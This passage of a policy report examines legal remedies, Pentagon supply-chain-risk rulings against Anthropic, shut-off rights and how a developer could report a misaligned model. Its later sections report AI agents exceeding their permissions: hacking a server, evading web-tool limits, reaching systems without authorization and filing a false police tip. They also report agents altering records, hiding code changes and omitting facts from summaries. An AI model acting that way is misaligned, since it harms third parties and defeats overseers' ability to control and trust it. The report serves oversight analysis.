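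Federal district courts have broader powers to order officials to follow the law, but they generally turn away cases that are really about a contract, because Congress assigned those to the Court of Federal Claims. Anthropic's March 2026 injunction came from a district court, but the company was challenging unlawful punishment, not trying to enforce a license.

The developer could try a copyright or patent claim instead, which would not depend on a contract with the government. Private companies often get injunctions against infringers this way. But when the infringer is the government, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, *Patent and copyright cases*, limits owners to "reasonable and entire compensation" and requires them to file in the Court of Federal Claims. In practice, the government can use the work without permission and pay for it later.

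The same law protects contractors that infringe with the government's authorization or consent. Wiley's *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors* (2026) traces this protection to a 1918 Supreme Court ruling that a shipbuilder was not protected from patent claims even when it built warships to the Navy's detailed specifications. Congress changed the law within months, partly because of wartime production demands.

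Two inventors recently sued AeroVironment, claiming that the Ingenuity helicopter, which the company helped build for NASA's Mars mission, infringed their drone patent. The courts held that they could not sue the company because it was working for the government with the government's consent. An operator that kept running Claude on the Pentagon's instructions would probably have the same protection against a copyright claim. An integrator that kept a copy for its own experiments probably would not, so a developer might get an injunction against that use.

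The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects weights. US copyright law requires a human author, and although engineers choose the training data and the model's design, software sets the individual weights. If copyright does apply, starting the model could infringe it, because the server must copy the weights from disk into memory. The ordinary program code that runs the model is much more likely to be protected, but the government could replace that code and keep the weights.

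Bitmanagement, a German software company, won a copyright case like this against the US Navy but received little money. The Navy had bought the company's 3D graphics program through a reseller and installed it on hundreds of thousands of computers. Bitmanagement sued in 2016, and in 2021 an appeals court found that the Navy had infringed its copyright by failing to keep track of users as the license required. The company sought hundreds of millions of dollars but was awarded $154,400, and its last appeal failed in 2025. The Navy uninstalled the program soon after Bitmanagement sued, though no court had ordered it to. A lawsuit can therefore lead an agency to remove software, but the Navy could do without this program more easily than a unit could do without a model that sorts its intelligence.

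A developer also can't safely sue for money in one court and an injunction in another. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1500, the Court of Federal Claims can't hear a claim if the developer already has a suit over the same matter pending against the government elsewhere.

### Whether trade secret law is any better

Trade secret law suits weights better than copyright does. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and it doesn't require a human author. Developers guard their weights closely, so they would have a good chance of showing that the weights are a trade secret. The limits in § 1498 don't apply to trade secret claims, because that law covers patents and copyright.

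Trade secret law probably wouldn't help the developer much against the government itself. The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, exempts otherwise lawful activity by government agencies. The developer could argue that the government had taken its property without paying. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property, but the usual remedy is money. Running the model also doesn't reveal the weights to anyone new, so the developer would have a stronger complaint if the Pentagon gave a copy to a rival developer.

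A claim against the operator or integrator is more promising, because courts can issue injunctions against private companies that misuse trade secrets. The developer could argue that the company had no right to keep using the weights after the license ended. If the court agreed, it could in principle order the company to stop running the model.

The company would reply that it was following lawful government instructions, which can be a defense for contractors. The judge would also have to consider the public interest. In 2008, the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on Navy sonar training that a lower court had ordered to protect whales, giving great weight to naval officers' views on military readiness. Most judges would be reluctant to overrule commanders who wanted to keep using the model, even if the developer argued that stopping a misaligned model would make the military safer.

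| Developer's claim | Against whom | Likely remedy | Could a court stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a procurement contract | The government, if the developer has a direct contract | Money, or a ruling on what the license allows | Very unlikely |
| Breach of an "other transaction" agreement | The government | Probably money | Very unlikely |
| Patent or copyright infringement | The government, including for use by its contractors | Money | No |
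| Misuse of a trade secret | The government | Possibly money for taking property | Very unlikely |
| Misuse of a trade secret | The operator or integrator | Money or an injunction | Possibly, but government instructions may be a defense |

### How secrecy makes a claim harder to prove

A developer may not know that the government is still using its model, and an integrator may not be allowed to say which units have a copy. A Top Secret clearance doesn't solve this, because the government also decides who needs to know about each program.

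Some software licenses let the vendor audit the customer. GSA's terms allow this at the vendor's expense. If the auditor finds a discrepancy, the vendor can bill the agency, which can dispute the charge. If an auditor found ten unlicensed copies of Claude, the agency might therefore pay Anthropic for ten more licenses and keep all the copies. On a classified network, the auditor would also need a clearance and the agency's permission to enter.

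The developer would also have trouble calculating what the government owed it. A contractor claiming more than $100,000 under the standard disputes clause must certify that its supporting data are accurate and complete to the best of its knowledge. Anthropic could estimate the price of a license, but it would struggle to estimate how many people had used a model on a network it can't see.

If the case reached court, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege and refuse to reveal evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. It did so in a long dispute over the A-12, a stealth aircraft that General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas were developing for the Navy. The Navy terminated the contract for default in 1991, as Trope notes. The companies argued that the government had caused their delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology, but they could not prove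 this without exposing secrets.

In 2011, the Supreme Court held that when secrecy prevents a court from resolving a government contract dispute like this, the court should leave both sides where they were before the lawsuit. In the A-12 case, neither side could recover money from the other on those claims. If a court took the same approach to a dispute over a misaligned model, the model would keep running.

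### What influence the developer still has

The developer has more influence when a license is about to expire. Under GSA's terms, a subscription can't renew automatically without the government's consent. GSA wrote this rule to protect agencies from unwanted bills, but it also means someone has to decide whether to continue. Agency lawyers would be uncomfortable with a unit running unlicensed software, even if a court was unlikely to stop it. The developer doesn't gain this influence if the license is perpetual, and many federal contracts let the government extend them for another year or more without the vendor's agreement.

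Google waited for its Maven contract to end and chose not to seek more work on the project. According to Trope, it still won other work from the Navy, the Air Force and the CIA over the next three years. That is encouraging for a developer that wants to leave quietly, although Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that the Pentagon can react much more harshly. Google's exit ended only its own involvement, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies.

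Withholding new versions would put more pressure on the Pentagon over time, because a model that never changes soon falls behind its competitors. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government that holds the weights does not depend on the vendor's policies. The paper is mainly about models whose weights anyone can download, but the argument also applies to a copy of Claude on a Pentagon server. The copy would remain usable for years, though the Pentagon would increasingly want something better. It could get a better model from another developer, since it now has ChatGPT and Grok on its classified systems.

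Refusing technical support makes little sense if the developer is worried about misalignment. The analysts would still have the faulty model but would lose contact with the people most likely to understand what was wrong with it. The developer would do better to offer a corrected model for free if the operator deletes the old weights and their backups.

The Pentagon might well accept a replacement, because it would get a better model without losing the tool. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2026) already lets the government require a vendor to replace a product that doesn't meet the contract's requirements. The developer can't make the government use this right, but it can make it easy to use by having a replacement ready and explaining exactly how to reproduce the fault.

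## Can a developer reserve a shut-off right, and what has it cost to try?

A developer can ask for a contractual right to shut off its model, and no law forbids the Pentagon from agreeing. But the Pentagon now wants its AI contracts to allow any lawful use, and no public contract lets a developer suspend or withdraw a model on a classified network or veto its use. Anthropic asked for much less, a ban on two uses, and lost its Pentagon business. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion, and its reasoning would probably apply to a shut-off right too.

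### The "any lawful use" policy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. The order was part of an AI strategy memo, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon had demanded the same term from Anthropic in fall 2025, when the two were discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil platform.

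The policy is about what models are used for, not faults in the models, so a contract could in theory also let the developer withdraw a misaligned model. But Hegseth seems to read the policy more broadly. On February 27 he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, which a developer with a right of withdrawal could interrupt.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration drafted a similar clause that would give the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. For a developer that wants a shut-off right, "irrevocable" is a bigger problem than "any lawful government purpose" because it rules out withdrawal for any reason.

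### What the public contracts allow

OpenAI accepted a version of the term in the deal it announced on February 27. The excerpt it published lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly refer to what existing law and policy already require. Allowing all lawful uses could conflict with OpenAI's control over its safety stack. If a filter blocked a lawful request, the Pentagon could argue that it had paid for an answer, and OpenAI could argue that it had the right to decide what the filter blocks. The published excerpt doesn't make clear which argument would prevail.

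OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government breaks its terms, but that right would not cover a fault in OpenAI's own model. The contracts released in September 2026 don't show whether OpenAI has another way to end the agreement, because the "System Oversight" section is redacted.

Less is public about the other two companies. xAI reportedly agreed in February to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. According to press reports in April, Google's classified agreement allows any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that neither side intends the model to be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

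| Developer | Uses allowed | Limits the developer kept | Public right to suspend, withdraw or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Those its usage policy permits | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | None found; the policy forbids uses but has no technical enforcement |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Red lines tied mostly to existing law; control of the safety stack | Termination if the government breaks the terms |
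| Google | Any lawful government purpose, reportedly | A statement of shared intentions, reportedly | Reportedly no veto |
| xAI | All lawful uses, reportedly | None public | None public |

### Anthropic's refusal

Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum at a meeting on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", according to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute. But he said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26.

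Anthropic based its two restrictions partly on how Claude behaves. In a January email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also warned that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. This is close to a worry about misalignment, since the model would be doing something nobody asked for.

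But Anthropic also had political and moral reasons. It thought AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that dropping the limits would betray the company's founding purpose. It never asked for a right to withdraw a faulty model, so the court cases that followed are only an indirect test of such a right, though the only one so far.

### Two definitions of supply chain risk

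The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two statutes at once. Both let it bar a supplier only if it finds in writing that doing so is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Small differences between the statutes' definitions of "supply chain risk" decided the two lawsuits.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
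| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" the product or its information |
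| Which court heard Anthropic's challenge | District court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review such exclusions |
| Outcome | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Upheld (September 25, 2026) |

Congress wrote § 3252 because it worried that global suppliers might slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". An American company in a contract dispute is an odd target for either law, but the wording of § 4713 could more easily be read to cover one.

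### The August ruling for Anthropic

Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto", and that this alone met the definition in § 3252. District Judge Rita Lin disagreed because she read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. Many defense suppliers could hide something in an update. Anthropic differed from them in that it had asked the Pentagon questions and publicly explained why it refused the terms.

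Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and left out the required discussion of alternatives.

Under this ruling, the Pentagon could not label a developer an adversary for openly proposing a shut-off clause. It could still reject the clause and hire another developer, since Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor.

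### The September ruling against Anthropic

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 the other way under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Anthropic had argued that Congress aimed the law at hostile states and other bad actors, so it applies only to suppliers that intend harm. The majority instead relied on the ordinary meaning of the law's verbs, "manipulate" and "deny", neither of which requires a bad motive. To "manipulate" a product is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" a function is "to decline to grant or allow" it. These definitions appear in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case. The majority accepted that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions" but held that only its actions count.

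Those actions include ordinary safety training. The D.C. Circuit said Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution. The court found that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. The operation was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns about it with Palantir, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes.

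The majority ruled against Anthropic even though the company had no remote kill switch. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber". A developer therefore can't avoid § 4713 by proving that it has no control over the copy already installed.

The majority also judged the Pentagon's procedure more leniently than Lin had. It allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" rather than study every contractor's use of Claude. It treated the lack of advance notice as harmless because Anthropic received the Pentagon's materials on March 19, responded to them, and was denied reconsideration on June 3.

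### Where the two rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, which has a narrower definition.

The two courts do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The majority relies on timing, in an argument that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the talks failed.

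The timing doesn't settle much, because Amodei's February 26 statement was both the final refusal and a public criticism. Lin had better evidence in Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers also told Lin that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever rights its contract gave it, which suggests that accepting the term might not have been enough. But Hegseth had tied his threat to that term before the public refusal.

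The D.C. Circuit's account is more worrying for a developer that wants a shut-off clause. The First Amendment protects a company when it criticizes the Pentagon's AI policy but, under this account, not when it insists on a contract term.

### Henderson's dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought that § 4713 did not cover Anthropic. Because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only subversive acts carried out by deception. She had taken a similar view at the May hearing, saying she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

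Her objection to the majority's definition applies directly to shut-off rights. If that definition is correct, she wrote, any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to manipulate its product. The company that replaces Anthropic would then have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to rehear the case before either the same panel or the full court (en banc). The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group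 of Catholic theologians have supported Anthropic.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records describe the threats it had in mind. This is a fair point about the law's purpose, but it may not persuade judges who think "any person" and "manipulate" are clear without the history.

The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. If the court agrees to rehear the case, it would normally set aside the panel's judgment while it decides.

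### What the refusal cost

Anthropic lost its Pentagon customers and the prospect of more work under an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its wider losses are harder to measure, but the company told the district court that the full restrictions would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

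These were worst-case forecasts by a company seeking a court order. Hegseth's original post barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government later conceded that the ban had no legal basis. Its lawyers also told the California court that the § 3252 designation would let defense contractors keep using Claude for other customers. Contractors could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

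The D.C. Circuit gave less weight to the harm, describing it in April as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But smaller developers would struggle to survive what Anthropic went through. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared the same treatment without any prior "findings or process". A developer's lawyers would now think hard before proposing any clause that resembles a veto.

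### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon has a serious argument, whatever its motives were in this case. A commander who plans an operation around a model has to know it will work the next morning. If the supplier can withdraw it, the commander depends on the judgment of executives who don't know the plan, don't answer to voters, and may be under pressure from employees, investors or foreign governments.

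A developer with a veto might also expand it later. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, warned the D.C. Circuit of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios. Anthropic had been dropping restrictions, not adding them, so the record gives little support to that fear. But a department that buys tools for years at a time can reasonably worry about who will run the supplier later.

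Limiting the shut-off right to cases of misalignment would not remove the worry. Misalignment depends partly on what the developer intended, so the developer has a large say in what counts. If a model trained to respect privacy helped with a lawful surveillance program, the developer might sincerely call that a training failure, while the Pentagon would think the model was working properly. A foreign intelligence service could also try to fake evidence of misalignment when a shut-off would help it.

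The military can already deal with dangerous equipment without giving the supplier a veto. In 2022 the Army grounded its Chinook helicopters after several engine fires. Honeywell, which makes the engines, said it had helped trace the problem to seals that didn't meet its specifications. The manufacturer supplied expertise, but the Army made the decision. This arrangement works well when the Army can examine a burnt engine, but it would work less well for a model that leaves inconvenient facts out of its summaries, because the Army would have to take much more of the developer's evidence on trust.

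### Whether a misalignment clause would count as a risk

A contract could allow every lawful use but let the developer order the model's removal if tests show that it is misaligned. Under the majority's reading of § 4713, the Pentagon could probably call this a supply chain risk. The developer counts as "any person" under the statute. Ordering removal means controlling the model's operation, and the statute also expressly covers a product's "retirement". The Army's analysts would lose their summaries, so the developer would have declined to allow a function, even though it was trying to protect them.

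The developer could answer that it has no control, because someone inside the network would have to carry out a shut-off order. That might persuade some judges, but the majority treated even a dispute over contract terms as a source of uncertainty for the Pentagon.

A better answer is that even when the definition is met, the secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would do. With a clause this narrow, the Pentagon has obvious alternatives, such as refusing to sign it, demanding a notice period, or keeping a second model ready. However, the majority gave Hegseth a lot of discretion on this point in Anthropic's case, so no developer should count on this argument.

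A clause that required the developer to report a fault but left the shut-off decision to an official would be much safer, because a warning doesn't control the model or deny anyone its use. Under Lin's reading of § 3252 or Henderson's reading of § 4713, the government could lawfully refuse a contract even over a clause that reserved a shut-off right, but it could not lawfully blacklist the company for it, because the developer would be acting openly.

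The majority's reading also covers much more than shut-off clauses. All the major developers train their models to refuse some requests, which arguably counts as manipulating a product to deny a function. The definition would then barely limit which companies the Pentagon could exclude, and in practice the secretary would decide. If motive is irrelevant, the Pentagon could also exclude a misaligned model under § 4713 even when its developer had made an innocent mistake, which might be useful.

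### Whether the Defense Production Act could force supply

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have compelled Anthropic to keep working for the Pentagon rather than excluding it. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industry toward military needs. The Pentagon did not carry out the threat. The district court later cited it as a reason to doubt that officials really saw Anthropic as a saboteur, because using the act would have treated the company as essential to national security.

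Under the Defense Production Act's main power, in 50 U.S.C. § 4511, the president can make companies accept defense orders and fill them before other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Willfully disobeying is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

How well the act would work depends on what the Pentagon ordered.

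| Order to the developer | How well the act fits |
|---|---|
| Deliver another copy of a model it already sells | Well, because this is an ordinary priority order |
| Supply that model without the usage policy | Unclear; companies can usually insist on their normal terms of sale, but the allocation power is broader |
| Retrain the model to remove its refusals | Poorly; this is arguably a new product, and the developer could claim that the government was compelling its speech |
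| Keep supplying a model the developer calls unsafe | Unclear; it depends partly on whether other customers can still buy it |

The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders (15 C.F.R. Part 700) let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, but they contain no general exception for a product that its maker considers dangerous. A developer that had withdrawn a misaligned model from every customer could argue that it no longer supplies the model, but one that still sold it to banks would have a much weaker case. The developer also couldn't justify a refusal by citing the risk of lawsuits, because the Defense Production Act protects companies from damages for harm caused by obeying an order.

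A president might use the act to order a product even if the company says it doesn't supply it. In March 2020 President Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had not sold before. General Motors was already preparing to build them with a ventilator manufacturer, so no court had to decide whether it could have refused.

The Pentagon would need the act only to get a fresh copy, a new version or help from the developer's engineers, not to keep running a model it already had.

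## If the developer finds the model misaligned, whom can it tell, and must anyone act?

A developer can warn almost any part of the government. But no public rule clearly requires the developer to report a misaligned model, or an official to stop the model once warned. Pentagon policy calls for the ability to deactivate AI that behaves unexpectedly, but doesn't specify when anyone must do so. The developer also has to discover the fault first, which can take months even with a complete record of what the model did.

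### How a developer would find the fault

Anthropic can't see classified use of Claude Gov, so its best evidence of misalignment would come from testing its own copy, which has the same weights. A fault in the public version of Claude would be weaker evidence. The two versions probably share most of their training, but some of it must differ, because Anthropic has said that Claude Gov refuses fewer requests involving classified material.

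The government's copy may also have had extra training. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that Pentagon data has been used for fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to particular work. If an agency fine-tuned the model itself, Anthropic would have only the original. The company's tests could miss a fault that fine-tuning introduced or find one that it removed. An official who received a warning could reasonably ask whether it applied to the agency's version.

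Some faults are hard to see even with full access. In 2026 case studies, Anthropic described AI agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabeling a transcript. Someone who read only the finished work would struggle to notice any of these.

### How long discovery took in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool.

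In one case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders and filled in the form as if it might know something about a case. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it. The full gap between the tip and Anthropic's report was closer to 12 weeks.

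Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of transcripts, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August, when it was gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

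These were isolated actions among an enormous number of records, so a fault that appeared every day would probably surface sooner. Anthropic also judged that the October cases had minimal impact. But it had the transcripts in every case, and it has none from the classified networks, so it might never learn of a fault that appeared only in intelligence work.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't finish a task. On a classified system, the same behavior might lead a model running a nightly job to look for another way into a folder of intercepted messages it couldn't open. There is no public evidence that Claude Gov did anything like this.

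### Whether the developer has to report it

Most reporting rules are about hacking or serious physical harm, so they fit a fault found in laboratory tests badly.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline and recipient | Would it cover the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon cyber-incident clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) | Cyber incidents affecting contractors' unclassified systems that hold protected defense information | 72 hours, to the Pentagon | Probably not |
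| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Only in serious cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours, to a state office | Only in serious cases |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office | Not for a purely military version |
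| June 2026 executive order | Nothing; taking part is voluntary | None | No |

The Pentagon wrote its clause with break-ins in mind. If researchers find a fault while testing a model on an ordinary commercial cluster, no incident has occurred on a system the clause covers. The rules for cleared contractors mainly protect classified information, which a laboratory test needn't involve.

A 2019 purchasing rule for hardware comes closer to what this case needs. It required contractors to report major defects in common parts to a shared database within 60 days, so that other buyers of the same part would find out. But the rule exempted products bought under the commercial purchasing procedures, which agencies often use to buy software.

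California's law comes closest to naming misalignment. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

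California would probably not require a report from the researchers who discovered that their model hides its earlier mistakes by leaving messages out of its summaries. The model deceived its readers, but it didn't try to escape the developer's controls, and the researchers caught it in a test. If California did require a report, the state office could pass it to the federal government but could not order the Pentagon to do anything, and New York's law has the same weakness.

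The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. But if the public version of the same model caused a serious incident in Europe, the developer would have to tell the AI Office in Brussels. American officials might then learn of the fault, though slowly and indirectly.

*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers and a clearinghouse for finding and patching software vulnerabilities. The framework concerns models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order also expressly disclaims any power to make developers get a license or advance approval. The clearinghouse might pass on a warning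 about a model that breaks into systems, but a model's misleading summaries are not a software vulnerability that anyone could patch.

Fear of a fraud case may do more than any of these rules to make a developer report a serious fault. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government for a product that fails an important contract requirement can owe triple damages. A developer, even one working as a subcontractor, would run that risk if it kept quiet about such a fault while collecting its fees.

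Reporting the fault lowers the developer's risk of fraud liability. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government knows about a violation and pays anyway, that is strong evidence that the violation was not important enough to support a fraud claim. The developer therefore has a good financial reason to warn the contracting officer, but the officer can still keep paying for the model and using it.

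### Whom the developer could tell

The developer's best first contact is the program office that runs the application, if it knows which office that is. The office's staff can pause an automatic job, contact the authorizing official and arrange a secure line for classified details. A developer that sold its model through an integrator may know only the integrator. It would also have to word the warning carefully, since the Pentagon held an Anthropic executive's comment to a contractor against the company.

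The government's AI testers can't order a model shut off, but they could make the developer's warning more believable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The NSA has an AI Security Center that can work with classified information. If either reproduced the fault, an official would no longer have to rely on the developer's word. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a shift under Trump from voluntary testing at NIST toward testing inside the national security agencies. The NSA is therefore probably now the better place for a developer to take concerns about a model on a classified network.

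In its December 2025 defense act, Congress also told the Pentagon to set up a team to assess and oversee its AI models. The team's assessment framework isn't due until June 2027.

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate a developer's warning and recommend shutting off the model, but can't order it. If an inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem to the head of an agency, the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days, but can attach comments and leave the model running.

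Individual researchers can go to the inspector general too. Federal law (10 U.S.C. § 4701) protects employees of Pentagon contractors and subcontractors from retaliation if they report a substantial and specific danger to public safety to an inspector general, a member of Congress or the officials who manage the contract. The law exempts the intelligence agencies, whose contractors' employees have separate protections. Neither set of rules lets anyone give classified information to a person without clearance. That limit would matter less to researchers who had tested only a commercial model, since their results don't become classified just because the military uses a similar one.

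Members of Congress can demand answers, hold hearings and cut funding, but a committee chair can't order an engineer to stop a model. The armed services and intelligence committees can do some of their work in secret, which makes telling them more useful to a developer than issuing a press release.

The White House can act much faster. In June, it restricted Fable 5 less than a day after Amazon's warning. That is encouraging for anyone with a credible warning, but the government gave up little by restricting a public product that its own operations did not depend on. Anthropic also briefed the White House on the October cases that involved government websites, and it notified each agency. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the administration was working privately with companies on safety measures. A large developer can therefore probably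 reach a senior official, but a smaller one may not know whom to call.

Emil Michael said in June that companies should be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). He was talking about what companies release to the public. The Pentagon has not published an equivalent expectation that companies report faults in models it already has.

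### What the Pentagon's own policies require

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. The "governable" principle requires it to design AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That description fits a misaligned model well, whether or not a hacker caused the problem. The principles also cover non-combat work, so they apply to the Army's message summaries.

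However, this requirement is about how engineers build systems. The Army could satisfy it by giving an administrator a working off switch, even if the administrator never used it. The principle sets no evidence threshold or deadline, and it doesn't identify who has to decide.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is more specific but covers much less. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its aim is "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). Failures include software errors, malfunctions and enemy hacking.

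The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. An official calls the revision "a clarification, not a major change" on the website of DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology program. Weapons must give trained operators "clear procedures" to "activate and deactivate system functions". If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. The 2023 version also ties the use of AI in weapons to the 2020 principles.

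None of this would normally apply to a language model that summarizes messages, because it isn't a weapon. The boundary is less clear if the model ranks targets and passes the list to a system that fires at them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

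### What the 2026 directives changed

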